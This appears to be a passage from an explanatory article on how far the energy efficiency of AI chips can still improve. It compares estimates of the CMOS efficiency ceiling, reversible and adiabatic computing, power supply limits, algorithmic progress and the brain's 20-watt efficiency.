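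The main disagreement is over how much energy a signal needs in a working circuit. Ho and colleagues' middle value for one switch is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or about 40 kT. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2022), where Frank then worked, start from a similar minimum but multiply it by roughly 500, because a signal in a fast circuit has to drive transistors wider than the minimum, feed several gates at once and charge the wires between them. Frank and Edwards expected the typical energy of a signal to level off at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules around 2030. At Ho and colleagues' central ceiling, an entire four-bit operation uses about that much.

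If each of the 30 switches in the simplest multiplier used as much energy as one of Frank and Edwards' signals, an operation would take 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Rubin uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, so the headroom would be about ninefold, or three doublings, instead of 240-fold.

The two estimates also measure different things. The twofold figure covers individual gates, but chips can also become more efficient by using fewer gates for each operation. Frank and Edwards compared two record-holding American supercomputers, ASCI Red of 1997 and Frontier of 2022. Efficiency rose about 40,000-fold between them, with better devices contributing a factor of 200 and better architecture a factor of 208. At that pace, architecture alone would double efficiency every 3.2 years even if gates stopped improving. This can't continue indefinitely, since every operation needs some gates.

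Frank works for Vaire Computing, a start-up developing an alternative to conventional chips, and so has an interest in showing that their limit is close. But the twofold projection comes from the industry's roadmap. Ho and colleagues' estimate puts the limit too far away, because they counted only the short wires of the arithmetic unit. By their figures, fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, the energy of 100 of Rubin's four-bit operations. The central ceiling is therefore better read as an outer bound. A forecast that chips will keep improving by 40 percent a year into the 2040s relies on gains that are not on the industry's roadmap.

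Inefficient gates also limit how much a chip can do at once. The roadmap projects many more transistors per chip by 2037, but Frank and Edwards calculated that using them at full speed would take about eight times as much power per unit of area. A chip that now draws 700 watts would draw about 5,600 watts and need much more cooling.

### How reversible computing would avoid the limit

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. A *reversible* computer avoids erasure by using gates whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. One such gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it then holds the output of an ordinary AND gate, and the other two bits still hold the inputs.

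A long calculation would fill the memory with these preserved values, and erasing them would use the energy that preserving them had saved. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to clear them without erasure. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs it backwards until the memory returns to its starting state. This takes about twice as many steps, plus extra memory.

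Saving energy in practice also requires a different way of charging the circuit. A conventional chip connects each gate abruptly to the full supply voltage. With capacitance C and voltage V, this wastes ½CV² as heat, however low the resistance of the path. In *adiabatic* switching, the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, and the loss is about

CV² × RC/t

where R is the resistance. If RC is one picosecond and the voltage takes 100 picoseconds to rise, the loss is only a fiftieth of the conventional one. The circuit then returns most of the energy to the power supply for reuse. Going more slowly saves more, until leakage takes over. Leakage losses grow in proportion to t while switching losses shrink in proportion to 1/t, so the total is lowest when the two are equal.

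Computing without heat faces obstacles besides leakage. In 2022, Hannah Earley of the University of Cambridge rigorously analyzed how efficient reversible computers could be and found that they must still emit some heat, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

In preliminary simulations, Frank and Edwards found that adiabatic switching could make the basic circuits up to 400 times as efficient as conventional ones. But that result is for chips that each use about a hundredth of a watt, and it doesn't include the extra steps of reversible calculation. Reversible chips are also slow, which is a serious drawback while chips cost far more than the electricity they use. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity at about $3,000 over five years. If a chip used no electricity but ran at half the speed for the same price, the owner would have to spend another $30,000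 on a second chip to save $3,000. Reversible chips become more attractive if hardware gets cheaper, or if heat prevents manufacturers from stacking more layers of transistors.

Reversible computing hardware is still experimental. Researchers have known since 1993 that ordinary CMOS can run fully adiabatic circuits, according to *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020). Vaire has made a first test chip in standard CMOS and says it recovers energy at the level of logic gates, according to AI Infra Summit's *Introduction to Near-Zero Energy Computing* (2025). Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the company wants its second chip to approach 1 GHz, still well below the speed of current processors. Designers still need circuits that store and return energy with very little loss, a way to deliver the rising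 and falling voltage across a whole chip, and new design software, according to Frank's *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing* (2022).

Yokohama National University in Japan has made working reversible chips from superconductors. In simulations, the chips dissipate less energy than the Landauer limit, even for their operating temperature of about 4 kelvin. The refrigerator uses a lot of extra energy, since removing one joule of heat at 4 kelvin takes at least 74 joules of work.

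### More chips and more power

A ceiling on operations per joule doesn't limit total computation, which also depends on the energy supply:

operations per year = operations per joule × joules per year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency contributes a factor of 1.4, the remaining factor of 1.8 comes from running more chips on more electricity. If efficiency stopped improving and electricity use kept growing at the same rate, computing power would still double every 14 months instead of every nine.

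Electricity for AI data centers would become harder to find as their demand grew. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts their capacity at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that American data centers alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues, compared with an average of 120 gigawatts for all of American industry in 2025. Ostrovsky thinks supply will probably keep up, because companies willing to pay for the chips can also pay for the power. xAI, for example, used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data center running in 122 days.

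Ho and colleagues multiplied their 16-bit ceiling by the world's energy use in 2021 and got about 10³⁵ operations a year. According to Ostrovsky, recent frontier training runs use around 10²⁶ operations, so training computation could grow a billionfold, or double 30 times, before reaching that limit. It has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, and at that pace it would reach the limit in 13 years. The trend would almost certainly stop sooner for lack of money, since no company could buy all the world's energy.

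The economic model *GATE* uses a higher limit, 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. Its developers multiplied Ho and colleagues' four-bit ceiling, rounded to 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, by 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth in a year. That 1 percent is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, roughly 100 times what people use now and nearly 60,000 times the capacity of AI data centers in late 2025. If AI's power use kept roughly doubling every year, as it has lately, it would reach 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts in 16 years.

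The 1 percent figure is a reasonable judgement about how much heat the planet can tolerate, not a law of physics. Spread over the Earth's surface, 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts is 3.4 watts per square metre. If the energy came from nuclear or fossil fuel, the heat would warm the planet almost as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. The limit also assumes that every chip has reached the CMOS ceiling and that none uses reversible computing.

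Computation in *GATE* levels off gradually:

usable computation = installed computation / (1 + installed computation / limit)

At a tenth of the limit, 9 percent of the installed computation is unusable, and at the limit, half of it is. Users of the model also choose a maximum for hardware performance per dollar, and the growth rate falls in proportion to the number of doublings left, as on a Gompertz curve. If energy efficiency followed the same rule, Rubin's successors would take 11 years to complete the first half of their 7.9 doublings, instead of 8 years at a constant pace, and would never quite complete the second half.

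### Better algorithms on the same chips

The amount of computation needed for a given ability also falls as researchers improve their methods. Forecasters often combine this with hardware in a measure called *effective compute*:

effective compute = operations performed × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations. The studies that *GATE* draws on found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 9 to 16 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, December 2025) estimates a much faster improvement of about sixfold a year. At that rate, three years of better algorithms on unchanged chips would raise effective compute 216-fold, nearly as much as the headroom between Rubin and the CMOS ceiling. At the slowest of the older rates, a gain of that size would take about ten and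 a half years.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

A hardware stall might still slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs. If chips stopped improving, companies would have to buy more chips and electricity to run more experiments, or choose their experiments better.

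Some algorithmic gains have an obvious ceiling. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes this point about optimizations that fit a program to particular hardware. For example, if a program keeps a chip busy 40 percent of the time, better scheduling can speed it up at most 2.5-fold. There is no accepted limit for algorithmic progress as a whole, and *GATE* lets its users choose one. Proven lower bounds on running time cover well-defined tasks such as sorting a list, but not tasks such as writing a good legal argument. The irreducible loss of a language model limits how well it can predict text, but not how few operations it needs to reach that level.

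### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain shows that general intelligence can run on very little power. It uses about 20 watts, while a single Rubin chip uses about 1,800. Over its first 20 years, a brain consumes roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours, about as much electricity as an average American household uses in four months. Training xAI's Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, according to Ostrovsky. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because a trained model can serve millions of people while each person has to learn separately, and because evolution did some of the brain's training in advance.

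Comparing the efficiency of single operations is harder. Frank and Edwards estimated very roughly that the brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, fire 700 trillion times a second in total, using 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per firing. If one firing counts as one eight-bit operation, Rubin uses about 3.6 times as much energy as the brain for the same work. But that equivalence is a guess. A synapse may do more than a single multiplication, or much of its activity may be unnecessary for thinking, and either could change the ratio by a large factor.

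If one firing in the brain is roughly equivalent to one computer operation, most of the brain's energy advantage over AI must come from needing fewer operations, which would mean that algorithms could still improve a great deal. If a firing is equivalent to thousands of operations, the advantage comes mainly from the brain's hardware. Either way, the brain is proof that a machine with its abilities could in principle run on 20 watts, though engineers may not know how to build one.

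The brain's efficiency is not a physical ceiling for computers, because it reflects biological constraints. The brain evolved from living cells, has to fit through the birth canal, runs on food, and sends signals at no more than about 100 metres per second. By Frank and Edwards' count, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, less than a hundredth of Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling for ordinary chips.
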